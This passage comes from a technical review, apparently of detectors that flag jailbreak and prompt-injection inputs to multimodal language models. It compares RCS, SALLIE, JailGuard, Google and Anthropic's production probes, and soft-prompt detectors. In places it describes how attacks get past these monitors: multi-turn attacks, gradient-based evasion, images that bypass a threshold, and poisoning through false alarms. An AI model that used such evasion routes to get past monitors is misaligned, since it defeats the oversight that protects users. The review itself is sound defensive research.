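| RCS, nearest neighbours | Qwen2.5-VL, layer 21 | 89.2% | 96.1% | 17.8% | 96.3% |
| RCS, Mahalanobis | InternVL3, layer 21 | 89.1% | 95.2% | 17.0% | 96.2% |
| RCS, nearest neighbours | InternVL3, layer 21 | 89.5% | 97.5% | 15.5% | 92.6% |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 71.7% | 70.6% | 27.1% | 78.9% |
| JailDAM, contrastive | CLIP | 84.5% | 93.4% | 24.4% | 91.5% |
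| Logistic regression | FLAVA | 59.8% | 37.6% | 18.0% | 61.7% |
| JailGuard | LLaVA | 76.2% | 86.0% | 35.3% | 77.8% |
| JailGuard | Qwen2.5-VL | 56.1% | 64.1% | 51.9% | 44.0% |

On LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version ranks inputs better, but the nearest-neighbour version produces fewer false positives and is slightly more accurate. The Mahalanobis version's AUROC is only half a point lower on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA, but its false positive rate rises from 15.2% to 24.2%.

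The likely cause is the threshold. Hua and colleagues choose it using validation data from the same sources as the training data, but it then has to work on new sources. Its effect also varies from run to run. On LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but its false positive rate had one of 5.2 points. The lowest false positive rate in any run was 2.8% for the Mahalanobis version and 1.7% for the nearest-neighbour version. An operator who trains the detector once could get a false positive rate well above or below the average.

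Hua and colleagues attribute the variation to training over a million parameters on 2,000 inputs. In an earlier version of the paper, they report trying to reduce it by compressing the hidden states beforehand, shrinking the network and restricting its training more strongly. These changes either hurt performance or did not clearly improve stability. They expect more data to reduce the variation, but Azov and colleagues trained the network on up to 1,500 examples per source and still found the nearest-neighbour version sensitive to the seed.

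RCS adds 4% to 5.5% to the time LLaVA's forward pass takes, and most of that comes from the projection. The nearest-neighbour version takes 26 milliseconds, of which the search itself takes only 4.

### A contrastive JailDAM, and a detector without hidden states

Hua and colleagues also tested JailDAM with a second autoencoder trained on attacks, to separate the benefit of using malicious examples from the benefit of using hidden states. This contrastive version subtracts the attack-trained autoencoder's reconstruction error from the benign autoencoder's, so the score is high when an input resembles the attacks more than the benign examples.

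The 12.6-point rise in AUROC is strong evidence that malicious examples help. At the chosen thresholds, however, nearly all of the gain came from catching more attacks. The false positive rate fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%, although false alarms were the main objection to the original JailDAM. The baseline may also understate JailDAM's performance, because the autoencoders in this comparison reconstruct CLIP embeddings directly, whereas the version by Nian and colleagues reconstructs an input's similarities to a memory of unsafe concepts.

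Classifiers trained on FLAVA embeddings did much worse, with an AUROC of 61.7% for logistic regression and 59.8% for k-means clustering. The paper concludes that access to the protected model's hidden states is essential. But the comparison changes both the classifier and the embeddings, so it cannot show which caused the difference. Hidden states may well be better, but the contrastive JailDAM uses only CLIP and has a slightly higher AUROC than HiddenDetect's 90.1% on LLaVA, so a detector can do fairly well without them.

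### Why JailGuard failed

JailGuard needs no training. It makes eight altered copies of an input, for instance by rotating or blurring the image or translating the text, and flags the input if the model's answers to them differ too much. The idea is that jailbreak attempts are fragile, so small changes should make some of the copies fail.

On Qwen2.5-VL, its AUROC was 44.0%, slightly worse than chance. Hua and colleagues examined the errors and found that both attacks and benign inputs could violate its assumption.

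Some attacks worked on every copy, so the model's answers were similar and JailGuard passed the input. In other cases the model refused every copy. JailGuard passed these inputs too because the answers were consistent, which counts as a missed attack even though the user obtained nothing harmful. A third group of attacks made the model begin with a long refusal before complying. When the model simply refused another copy, the shared opening made the two answers look alike.

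The false alarms came mostly from VizWiz, which supplies 45% of the benign test inputs. Rotating a photograph can change the correct answer to a question about it. The model can also read blurry text differently each time, as it did with one harmless image.

JailGuard's accuracy depends on how consistently the protected model behaves, so the same attack can be easy to detect on one model and impossible on another. Hua and colleagues caution that their settings may not have been the best. In a reproduction by Azov and colleagues, generating the eight answers took about 12.9 seconds per input.

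### Attacks spread over several turns

RCS failed most sharply on SafeMTData, whose attacks work toward a harmful aim over several innocuous-looking turns. RCS uses the hidden state just before the model answers the last turn, so it can in principle draw on the whole conversation. Hua and colleagues tested it on 100 SafeMTData inputs after adding between 0 and 50 others to the training data.

With no examples added, accuracy was 11.2%. If all 100 inputs were attacks, as the dataset's purpose suggests, RCS flagged them about as often as it flags harmless inputs. With 5 to 10 examples added, detection recovered to a level described as "near-perfect" in the earlier version of the paper, and performance on the original benchmark held up.

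An operator who discovers a new kind of attack could therefore adapt the detector quickly. However, the added examples and the test inputs come from the same dataset and probably share a style. None of the benign test sources focuses on long conversations, so the detector might have learned to flag that format. Testing it on harmless conversations of similar length would show whether it did.

The paper's explanation for the fast recovery is only partly convincing. The paper argues that the number of examples needed depends on how many dimensions the new attacks vary in, and that few of these remain after the projection. With two such dimensions, its formula gives 44 × C examples, where C is an unknown constant. This fits the observed recovery if C is between 0.1 and 0.3, but those values come from the same experiment. The proof is also only a sketch. One step has an error term that grows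 with all 256 dimensions of the compressed vector, and the final formula omits it.

The argument applies only to the Mahalanobis version. In the nearest-neighbour version, five new examples are too few to supply the 50th nearest malicious neighbour. If the detector still used the 50th neighbour, the new examples must have helped by changing the projection so that multi-turn attacks moved closer to the older malicious examples.

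### What an AUROC of 98.6% guarantees

A false positive rate of 10% or 15% is too high for most uses. Hua and colleagues argue that RCS would still catch most attacks at a stricter threshold because its AUROC is high. A short calculation gives the lowest true positive rate that this AUROC guarantees by itself.

AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Suppose that the true positive rate is t when the false positive rate is f. The curve never falls as f increases, so its height is at most t to the left of f and at most 1 to the right. The area is then at most f × t + (1 − f), which gives

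t ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / f

| False positive rate | Lowest possible TPR when AUROC is 98.6% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 1.4% | 0% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 86% |

An AUROC of 98.6% does not guarantee that a detector catches any attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. If 14 of the benchmark's 1,000 benign inputs scored higher than every attack and the rest scored lower than every attack, a detector would have this AUROC but catch no attacks until the false positive rate reached 1.4%. The AUROC would have to be at least 99.95% to guarantee that a detector catches 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

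The Mahalanobis version may do much better than this minimum, but the paper does not report its true positive rate at a low false positive rate. The problem has occurred in practice, when Learning to Detect failed on the MML attack at a strict threshold.

A strict threshold may also not keep false alarms low once the inputs change. Azov and colleagues set the threshold of the nearest-neighbour version to allow at most 0.1% false positives on validation data, but the detector still flagged 32% of the benign text inputs in their test on Phi-3.5.

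### No test against an adaptive attacker

Hua and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics section that attackers could study RCS to get around it, but they did not measure how hard that would be. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an attacker who adapts to RCS, and the held-out FigStep images and the perturbed images were not designed to lower the detector's score.

A white-box attacker could use gradients to evade RCS, because the compressed vector and the distances calculated from it change almost continuously with the hidden state. The altered input would still have to get the forbidden answer from the model. The multi-turn test suggests that an attacker may not need gradients. Before RCS had examples from SafeMTData, nearly nine in ten of that dataset's inputs got past it, although their makers had not designed them to evade RCS.

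## SALLIE: one detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and the problem of setting its threshold

RCS depends on a trained network, and its false positive rate varied considerably from one training run to the next. SALLIE, which Azov and colleagues built at the software company Intuit, compares an input's hidden states directly with those of stored examples, so it needs no such network. Its malicious class is also broader than that of RCS, covering prompt injections as well as jailbreak attempts, in text and in images. However, its thresholds were hard to set. Azov and colleagues chose them to allow at most 0.1% false positives on validation data, but they produced between 0% and 11% on test data.

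### Votes from the nearest neighbours

To set up SALLIE, an operator runs each labelled training input through the model once and stores its last-token hidden state at every layer. A new input also needs one forward pass. At each layer l, SALLIE finds the k stored hidden states with the highest cosine similarity to the new one and calculates

pₗ = (malicious examples among the k neighbours) / k

The score is the average of pₗ over a continuous range of layers. SALLIE flags the input if the score reaches the threshold τ.

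Suppose that k is 5 and the range covers three layers.

| Layer | Malicious neighbours out of five | pₗ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.6 |

The score is (0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8, or 12 malicious votes out of 15. A threshold of 0.65 would flag this input, but 0.85 would let it through. Averaging limits the influence of any single layer, but one layer can still change the result. If none of the neighbours at layer 12 had been malicious, the score would have been 0.6, and the input would have passed at both thresholds.

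The score also depends on which examples the operator has stored. Adding benign examples close to this input would push some malicious ones out of the nearest five and lower the score. An operator who updates the collection may therefore need a new threshold.

SALLIE has three settings besides τ: k, the layer range, and whether to compress the hidden states first with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which they vary most. All four settings can differ between text and images, but the stored examples form a single pool. When Azov and colleagues plotted the hidden states, text and images occupied different regions, so an image's nearest neighbours are probably mostly other images, which would limit the effect of pooling. They did not test whether the stored text examples help to detect attacks in images.

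### The data, and three ways to calibrate

The training set has about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious inputs. The validation set, which serves only to choose settings, has about 15,300 benign and 5,400 malicious ones. The test set is smaller.

| Test inputs | Benign | Jailbreak attempts | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 600 | 313 (StrongREJECT) | 600 (PIShield's dataset) |
| Images | 460 | 200 (FigStep) | 306 (VPI-Bench), 140 (ASTRA) |

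PIShield detects prompt injections in text. Different subsets of its dataset also supplied half of the malicious training inputs. VPI-Bench contains visual injections aimed at agents that operate a computer. ASTRA is a 2025 framework for testing AI agents. Azov and colleagues typeset its text injections as images in a format absent from the training data. FigStep may differ less from the training data, because 6,000 training examples came from JailbreakV-28K, which includes the same type of image.

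Azov and colleagues tried 175 combinations of k, PCA and layer range. For each one, they took the lowest threshold that kept the validation FPR at or below 0.1%, then chose the combination that missed the fewest validation attacks. They did this in three ways:

- Shared: Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, two small open models, use identical settings and thresholds, which must respect the limit on both.
- Threshold only: each model keeps the shared settings but gets its own threshold.
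- Full: each model gets its own settings and threshold.

The table gives F1 on the test set. The shared settings were chosen without Gemma-4, so its scores test whether those settings carry over to a new model.

| Model | Input | Shared | Threshold only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
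| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4 | Text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma-4 | Images | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The result for Phi-3.5 on images shows how much the threshold alone can matter. Its scores, and therefore its AUROC, were the same in the first two columns. The shared threshold was 0.90, because Gemma-3 needed one that high to stay within the limit. At Phi-3.5's own threshold of 0.68, SALLIE caught 630 of 646 attacks with no false alarms. A higher threshold cannot add false alarms, so the F1 of 0.50 at 0.90 means SALLIE caught only about a third of the attacks.

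Gemma-4's results suggest that the shared settings can work for a new model once it has its own threshold, but SmolVLM2 is a counterexample. No combination in the shared search kept it within the limit, and on text, no threshold did so with the shared settings. Its F1 of 0.32 comes from the threshold that came closest.

### How the 0.1% limit failed on test data

The next table follows the fully calibrated detectors from validation to test. All of them respected the 0.1% limit on validation data.

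| Model | Input | Threshold | Benign flagged, test | Attacks missed, validation | Attacks missed, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Text | 0.61 | 6.0% | 4% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 0.95 | 0% | 23% | 29.3% |
| Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.65 | 0.5% | 3% | 34.3% |
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.06 | 10.7% | 15% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 0.85 | 0.2% | 26% | 60.1% |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 0.96 | 0% | 29% | 71.8% |

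Out of 100,000 benign inputs, the detector would wrongly flag about 6,000 for Gemma-3 on text and more than 10,000 for Phi-3.5 on images, but the limit allows 100.

Much of this comes from the validation data. There were 1,000 benign validation images, so the limit allowed a single false alarm. They all came from one dataset, so the threshold reflected one kind of harmless image. The benign test images came from other sources, and Phi-3.5 wrongly flagged 5% of those from MM-Vet, 9% of those from HallusionBench and 37% of those from LLaVA-Bench. For text, 98% of the benign validation inputs were exam questions from one benchmark. Gemma-3 wrongly flagged 7% and 11% of the benign inputs from two of the test sources and none from the third, which consisted of hotel reviews.

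Phi-3.5's image threshold of 0.06 looks odd compared with the others. With eight layers and 11 neighbours at each, an input gets 88 votes, and five or six malicious votes are enough to flag it. This threshold could meet the limit only if the benign validation images had almost no malicious neighbours. Benign images from elsewhere evidently had a few more.

The search for the best settings made this worse. The full search for Phi-3.5 covered 175 combinations, including the shared settings, but selected others that did at least as well on validation data. On the test set, the selected settings gave 49 false alarms and the shared settings gave none. A search over many combinations can pick one that happens to suit the validation set. Without the test results, an operator would have had no reason to prefer the shared settings.

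Even the best result, no false alarms among 460 benign images, is not enough to confirm that the false-alarm rate is below the 0.1% limit. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is 0.8%, eight times the limit. To establish a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence level, an operator would need about 3,700 benign images without a false alarm.

The share of text attacks that Phi-3.5 missed also rose, from 3% in validation to 34% in the test. The validation set contains no prompt injections in text, so the search could not favour settings that detect them. But jailbreak attempts were also hard to detect, since Phi-3.5 missed 39% of those from StrongREJECT.

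### The 140 images that Gemma-3 missed

With full calibration, Gemma-3 missed all 140 ASTRA images, while Phi-3.5 missed none. Gemma-3 missed only 1% of VPI-Bench, which also consists of injections in images. Its overall F1 of 0.83 on images does not show this difference between the two sources.

Gemma-3's threshold for images was 0.95, which required about 178 of 187 votes to be malicious. An attack that received 90% malicious votes would still pass. Azov and colleagues don't report the scores of the ASTRA images, so these may have fallen just short of the threshold or far below it. A lower threshold would help only if they fell just short.

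The hidden states did contain usable information about these attacks. When Azov and colleagues replaced the last token's hidden state with the average over all tokens, Gemma-3 missed only 24% of the ASTRA images, and its FPR on images rose to just 1.7%. On text, however, averaging made both Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5 flag more than 80% of benign inputs.

### Comparison with RCS

Azov and colleagues gave the nearest-neighbour version of RCS the same data and the same 0.1% limit. The table compares the fully calibrated SALLIE with RCS, averaged over three training runs, and the other main baselines. The middle four columns give the share of attacks missed, and the last two give the share of benign inputs flagged.

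| Detector | F1 | Text jailbreaks | Text injections | Image jailbreaks | Image injections | Benign text | Benign images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.93 | 7% | 1% | 33% | 23% | 0% | 0.2% |
| RCS, Phi-3.5 | 0.91 | 17% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 32% | 9% |
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | 0.87 | 39% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE, Gemma-3 | 0.84 | 20% | 25% | 24% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 4% | 8% | 38% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
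| RCS, Gemma-3 | 0.81 | 31% | 31% | 0% | 15% | 4% | 34% |
| PIShield | 0.70 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| JailGuard | 0.61 | 12% | 80% | 61% | 44% | 8% | 13% |
| EEG-Defender | 0.56 | 82% | 62% | 0% | 9% | 77% | 53% |
| SALLIE, SmolVLM2 | 0.52 | 30% | 76% | 100% | 59% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.21 | 99% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| RCS, SmolVLM2 | 0.18 | 96% | 89% | 71% | 89% | 7% | 1% |

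Since 60% of the test inputs are attacks, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.75, which is higher than half of the entries in the table. This is why RCS on Phi-3.5 can have a better F1 than SALLIE while flagging a third of the benign text. In ordinary traffic, SALLIE's far lower false positive rate on text would matter more.

SALLIE has better averages than RCS on Gemma-3, but only because one of the three RCS runs went badly. Those runs had overall F1 scores of 0.88, 0.89 and 0.65, compared with 0.84 for SALLIE. SALLIE does not vary randomly between runs. This helps an operator who trains a detector once, but it does not protect against a change in the inputs.

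RCS was also sensitive to how its threshold was chosen. Under its own rule, which favours a balance between the two kinds of error, it flagged 93% of benign images on Phi-3.5 and 94% on Gemma-3. Under the 0.1% limit, these rates fell to 9% and 34%, still far above the target.

HiddenDetect also had to meet the limit, and it missed 94% of the image attacks.

### Text-only detectors on image attacks

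Three of the baselines process only text, so for an image attack they received only the text that came with the image. The perplexity filter, which flags text to which a small language model assigns low probability, missed every image attack because the instruction was in the image and the remaining text was not unusual.

EEG-Defender seems to contradict this, with an F1 of 0.81 on images and no misses on FigStep. It compares a text model's hidden states for each input with the average hidden states for attacks and for benign inputs. It never received the images, so it can only have reacted to the accompanying text, which an attacker can reword. It also flagged 53% of the benign image inputs, and flagging every input would have given an F1 of 0.74.

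PIShield trains a linear classifier on one layer of a text model. It flagged essentially every benign input in the test, despite the 0.1% limit on validation data. The calibration had selected layer 1 (the model's first or second layer), where one would expect little information about intent. The classifier may have learned to distinguish the validation datasets by their style. This result reflects the calibration data more than PIShield's design.

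### Commercial models as judges

Azov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to judge whether each input was an attack, without giving them examples. When a test input came with an application's instructions, the models received those too, so they could check whether the user was trying to override them.

GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite both did very well on text, with F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.97 and almost no false alarms. On images, their scores dropped to 0.85 and 0.54, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite missed three-quarters of the injections. On Phi-3.5, SALLIE did better than both on images with its own threshold (0.99) but worse on text (0.73). Together, these two results give SALLIE an overall F1 of about 0.85, below GPT-4.1-Mini's 0.93.

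SALLIE had tens of thousands of labelled examples, while the judges had only a description of the task. The judges are small models from 2025, so the results don't show how well current models would do. For an operator, the most useful finding is that the judges reached a near-zero FPR without calibration on similar data. However, if a judge answers only yes or no, the operator has no threshold to adjust when it misses too many attacks.

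### Detection time, and the missing adaptive test

SALLIE took 217 milliseconds to process a 1,000-token text with Gemma-3, 260 with SmolVLM2 and 712 with Phi-3.5. The forward pass took 174, 216 and 292 milliseconds respectively, and the neighbour search took the rest.

For images, the search took longer than the forward pass on all three models, and the total time rose to between 0.5 and 2 seconds, excluding the vision encoder. The full settings used no PCA for images, so SALLIE compared vectors of 2,000 to 3,000 numbers with about 64,000 stored examples. On Gemma-3, compressing the vectors to 64 numbers gave nearly the same accuracy on validation data. It also cut the search time from 1,024 milliseconds to under 50, and the stored image data from 10.4 gigabytes to about 0.3.

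Neither the main text nor the appendices report a test against an attacker who adapts to SALLIE. The ASTRA images got past one version of it completely, even though they were not adapted to it.

### Probes in production at Google and Anthropic

AI developers already use small classifiers on hidden states, usually called probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They also tested the probes on different distributions from those used for validation, so the results include the effect of drift.

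The table compares a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge. The selected probe averages its score over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Test inputs | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
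| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A threshold can stop working simply because prompts are longer. The long prompts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the average token score. Using the highest token score instead causes false positives, because a longer text has more chances to contain a stray high score. One such probe flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Scoring the text in windows reduces both problems, and it allowed the selected probe to handle long prompts after training only on short ones.

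The choice of weights also mattered. When Kramár and colleagues counted missed attacks a fifth as heavily, the selected design flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts but missed 17% of short attacks and 70% of the rewritten ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the rewritten attacks by disguising each request, and an attempt counted as a success only if it passed the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. In a separate experiment, an attacking model had up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had passed the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. This feedback gave no advantage over repeating the opening attempt. An automated search for better instructions to the attacker raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

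The paper's most practical answer to the threshold problem is two thresholds. The probe passes inputs with low scores and flags those with high scores, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. The findings informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini, but the paper gives no flag rate from live traffic.

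Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on the model's activations monitors each exchange while Claude is answering. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of both scores.

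During a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage uses some computation but doesn't block a user.

Anthropic's calibration also transferred much better than SALLIE's. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems, which used language models without a probe, to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. These systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Real conversations probably resemble future traffic more closely than exam questions do, and the narrow subject makes a low flag rate easier to achieve. Even so, a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers set to the same rate on WildChat.

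People also tried to defeat the system by querying the protected model, with rewards of up to $35,000. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, but none that worked on all eight. This is a much stronger test than a fixed dataset, although the attackers had no access to the probe's weights or activations.

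The security company NeuralTrust reports that Anthropic has since extended the design, and that Claude Opus 5 uses a probe and a second classifier for cyber requests as well.

Neither Kramár and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues describe a test with image inputs, but the models that such probes protect accept images, as Anthropic states for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. The published results therefore don't show whether a probe calibrated on text conversations keeps its error rates when a user adds a picture. SALLIE's full calibration gave Phi-3.5 a threshold of 0.65 for text and 0.06 for images.

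## Soft prompts and trained tokens as detectors

RCS, SALLIE and the probes at Google and Anthropic all classify hidden states that the protected model computes to predict its next word. Evidence of an attack may be only a small part of what such a state represents. A soft prompt adds a position to the input specifically for the detector, and training adjusts the vector at that position to make the resulting hidden state easier to classify.

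### Training a vector while the model stays fixed

Every token in a model's vocabulary has a fixed embedding. The vectors in a soft prompt match no token, so training can give them any values. To train a detector with one such vector, p, a developer adds p to the end of a labelled example and runs the model. A classifier turns the hidden state at p's position into a probability q that the example is an attack. The loss is

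L = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

where y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign example. Backpropagation calculates how L would change with each number in p, and gradient descent then moves p a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

p ← p − η ∂L/∂p

Here η is the step size. The classifier's weights change in the same way. The calculation runs through the model's layers but leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

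The vector p influences the hidden state through attention, the mechanism by which each position draws on earlier ones. Suppose that one of 100 tokens carries a signal, 1 in a harmful text and 0 in a harmless one, and the other 99 are irrelevant. A position that weights all tokens equally receives only 0.01 of the signal. Training can change p so that its position gives more weight to the informative token. If that token has an attention score of s and the others have 0, its weight is eˢ / (eˢ + 99). A score of 5 gives a weight of 0.60, which increases the gap between harmful and harmless texts from 0.01 to 0.60. A real model has many layers, each with many attention patterns, and p can only pick out signals that the fixed weights already make available.

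Appending a vector to the input doesn't change any earlier hidden states, so an operator can score the input and then remove the vector without affecting the model's answer.

In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the smallest version has 8,193 parameters, with 4,096 in its single vector and 4,097 in the linear classifier (4,096 weights and a bias). The network in RCS has over a million. Training takes more computation than this count suggests because the hidden state at p's position changes with every step, so a developer can't compute it once and store it like ordinary hidden states.

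### Learned prompts in CLIP

Two experiments from 2024 show what a few trained vectors can extract from a fixed model, although neither detects jailbreak attempts. Both use CLIP's text encoder as well as its image encoder.

*Proactive Adversarial Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for backdoored images, which contain a pattern, called a trigger, that makes an image classifier trained on poisoned data return a label the attacker chose. The detector places three trained vectors of 512 numbers each before the word "clean" and, in a second sequence, the same three before "backdoored". CLIP's text encoder converts each sequence into a single vector, and the detector chooses the label whose vector has the larger dot product with the image vector.

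The vectors were trained on five kinds of trigger and tested on a sixth, with equal numbers of clean and backdoored images. Average accuracy was 86% on both CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. When the ordinary words "a photo of" replaced the trained vectors, average accuracy was 52% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on GTSRB.

The image vectors were the same both times, so the gain came entirely from better text vectors. Choosing the larger dot product is the same as checking whether I · (T₂ − T₁) is positive, so training in effect finds a direction that separates the two groups. An ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors also does this, but Stein and colleagues did not compare against one. Their result shows that the image vectors contained the information, but not that a soft prompt is the best way to extract it.

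When the unseen trigger consisted of a few altered pixels, accuracy was only 59% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on GTSRB. Stein and colleagues suggest that such small changes barely affect the image vector. If so, no text prompt could recover the missing information. The detector also did worse when both the trigger and the dataset were new, averaging about 74% and 75% accuracy in the two directions.

Q16, an older classifier, recognises unsafe images by comparing CLIP's image vector with two learned prompts, one for acceptable and one for unacceptable content. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested it on about 10,000 images that they had labelled by hand. Its F1 ranged from 0.48 for harassment to 0.78 for shocking content, and it did not cover sexual images. Q16 was trained on real-world images. Its F1 for hateful content was lower on AI-generated images than on real-world ones (0.34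 compared with 0.64), but its F1 for shocking content was higher (0.84 compared with 0.63).

*Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024) added trained safety tokens among a multimodal language model's image tokens to indicate to the model whether an image is safe. A separate classifier, the "safety head", combines the image encoder's features with the text. Later systems connect the tokens and the classifier more closely by training a token to produce the hidden state that the classifier uses.

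### Test-Time Immunization: a token after the answer

*Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places one trained vector, called a gist token, after the user's question and the model's answer. A binary classifier predicts from the hidden state at that position whether the model has been jailbroken.

The check requires little computation because the gist token reuses the vectors that the model cached for earlier tokens while generating its answer. The model has to process only one new position. For a sequence of 2,000 tokens, Yu and colleagues estimate that the check takes about one thousandth of the total generation time, which is plausible because it requires about as much computation as generating one more token. In their timing test on Llama 2, the check raised the average time per input from 7.18 to 7.21 seconds, or 0.4%. Self Defense, which has a language model examine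 the finished answer, took 36.13 seconds.

These timings assume that the model has already generated its answer. The detector therefore cannot save the compute used to generate a harmful answer, and if the operator displays text as the model produces it, the user will have seen the whole answer before the detector classifies it. This is later than the usual standard for lightweight detectors, which is to decide before generation begins.

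Using the answer also changes what the detector looks for, as the labels in its training data show.

| Question | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Jailbroken |
| Harmful | Refusal | Not jailbroken |
| Harmless | Harmless | Not jailbroken |
| Harmless | Harmful | Jailbroken |

The label depends only on the model's answer, so a jailbreak attempt that the model refuses should pass, whereas RCS or SALLIE should flag it. The detector needs no examples of attacks, because a successful attack produces a harmful answer however the request is disguised. Yu and colleagues trained on plainly worded harmful questions and added random photographs for the multimodal version. Some of the questions came from MM-SafetyBench, which they also used for testing, so those test attacks were new only in form.

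The table shows how well the detectors recognised I-FSJ, a text attack that fills the prompt with examples, on Llama 2.

| Detector | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Defense | 64.4% | 42.9% | 14.2% |
| Linear probe on the last generated token | 88.5% | 77.4% | 0.7% |
| Gist token | 99.1% | 98.9% | 0.6% |
| Gist token, updated during the test | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.1% |

The gist token caught far more attacks than the linear probe at about the same false positive rate. This supports the idea that a trained position gathers information that the last ordinary token lacks, but the two detectors may also use different layers, which could account for part of the gain. The benign questions used for training and testing came from the same collection, so the low false positive rate may not hold for other users.

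The classifier could have learned to recognise a writing style, because an uncensored model wrote the harmful answers in the training data and other models wrote the rest. But style cannot explain the whole result, because Llama 2 wrote both the harmful and the harmless answers in the test.

On Llama 3, the same detector caught only 18.2% of attacks. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the attacks, which averaged 3,061 tokens, while questions in the training data averaged 13 and answers 271. The attention example above shows how this could happen. With 3,000 tokens instead of 100, a score of 5 gives the informative token a weight of only 0.05. Google's simple probe also failed on long attacks. Yu and colleagues suggest training on examples of different lengths but did not test this.

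### Why attack success does not measure the gist token

Test-Time Immunization both detects jailbreak attempts and trains the protected model to refuse them. When the detector flags an answer, the system pairs the user's question with a refusal and fine-tunes the model on the pair, using LoRA on the last 15 layers. The detector's hidden state comes from an earlier layer, so this training does not affect it. The system also updates the gist token and its classifier with the flagged example.

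On three versions of LLaVA-1.6, FigStep's success rate fell from 100% to between 0.6% and 1.8%. On the two versions tested with MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 1.0% and 4.8%. In the second half of each test, no attack succeeded. Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer does not begin with a known refusal phrase. After the fine-tuning, the models refused between 0% and 2.3% of ordinary requests.

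These results are weak evidence of the detector's accuracy. In the text attack on Llama 3, the detector caught only 40% of attempts even with updates, but the attack's success rate fell from 94.3% to 1.0% because a few early detections were enough to train the model to refuse the rest.

This works best when the same kind of attack repeats, as it did in these tests, where attacks made up half of the inputs. After the system had adapted to FigStep and stopped updating, 84.3% of MM-SafetyBench attacks still succeeded. When it had adapted to MM-SafetyBench instead, no FigStep attacks succeeded. A new kind of attack can therefore get through until the detector flags an example. The published algorithm returns even a flagged answer to the user, though an operator could easily change that.

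False alarms have lasting effects in this design because they become training data. In the MM-SafetyBench test on the smaller LLaVA model, a version that classified the last token's final hidden state ended up refusing 10.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 2.3% for the version with the gist token. A user who could provoke false alarms might be able to make the model refuse other people's harmless requests, but Yu and colleagues did not test for this.

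### The Safety Reminder: a soft prompt inside the answer

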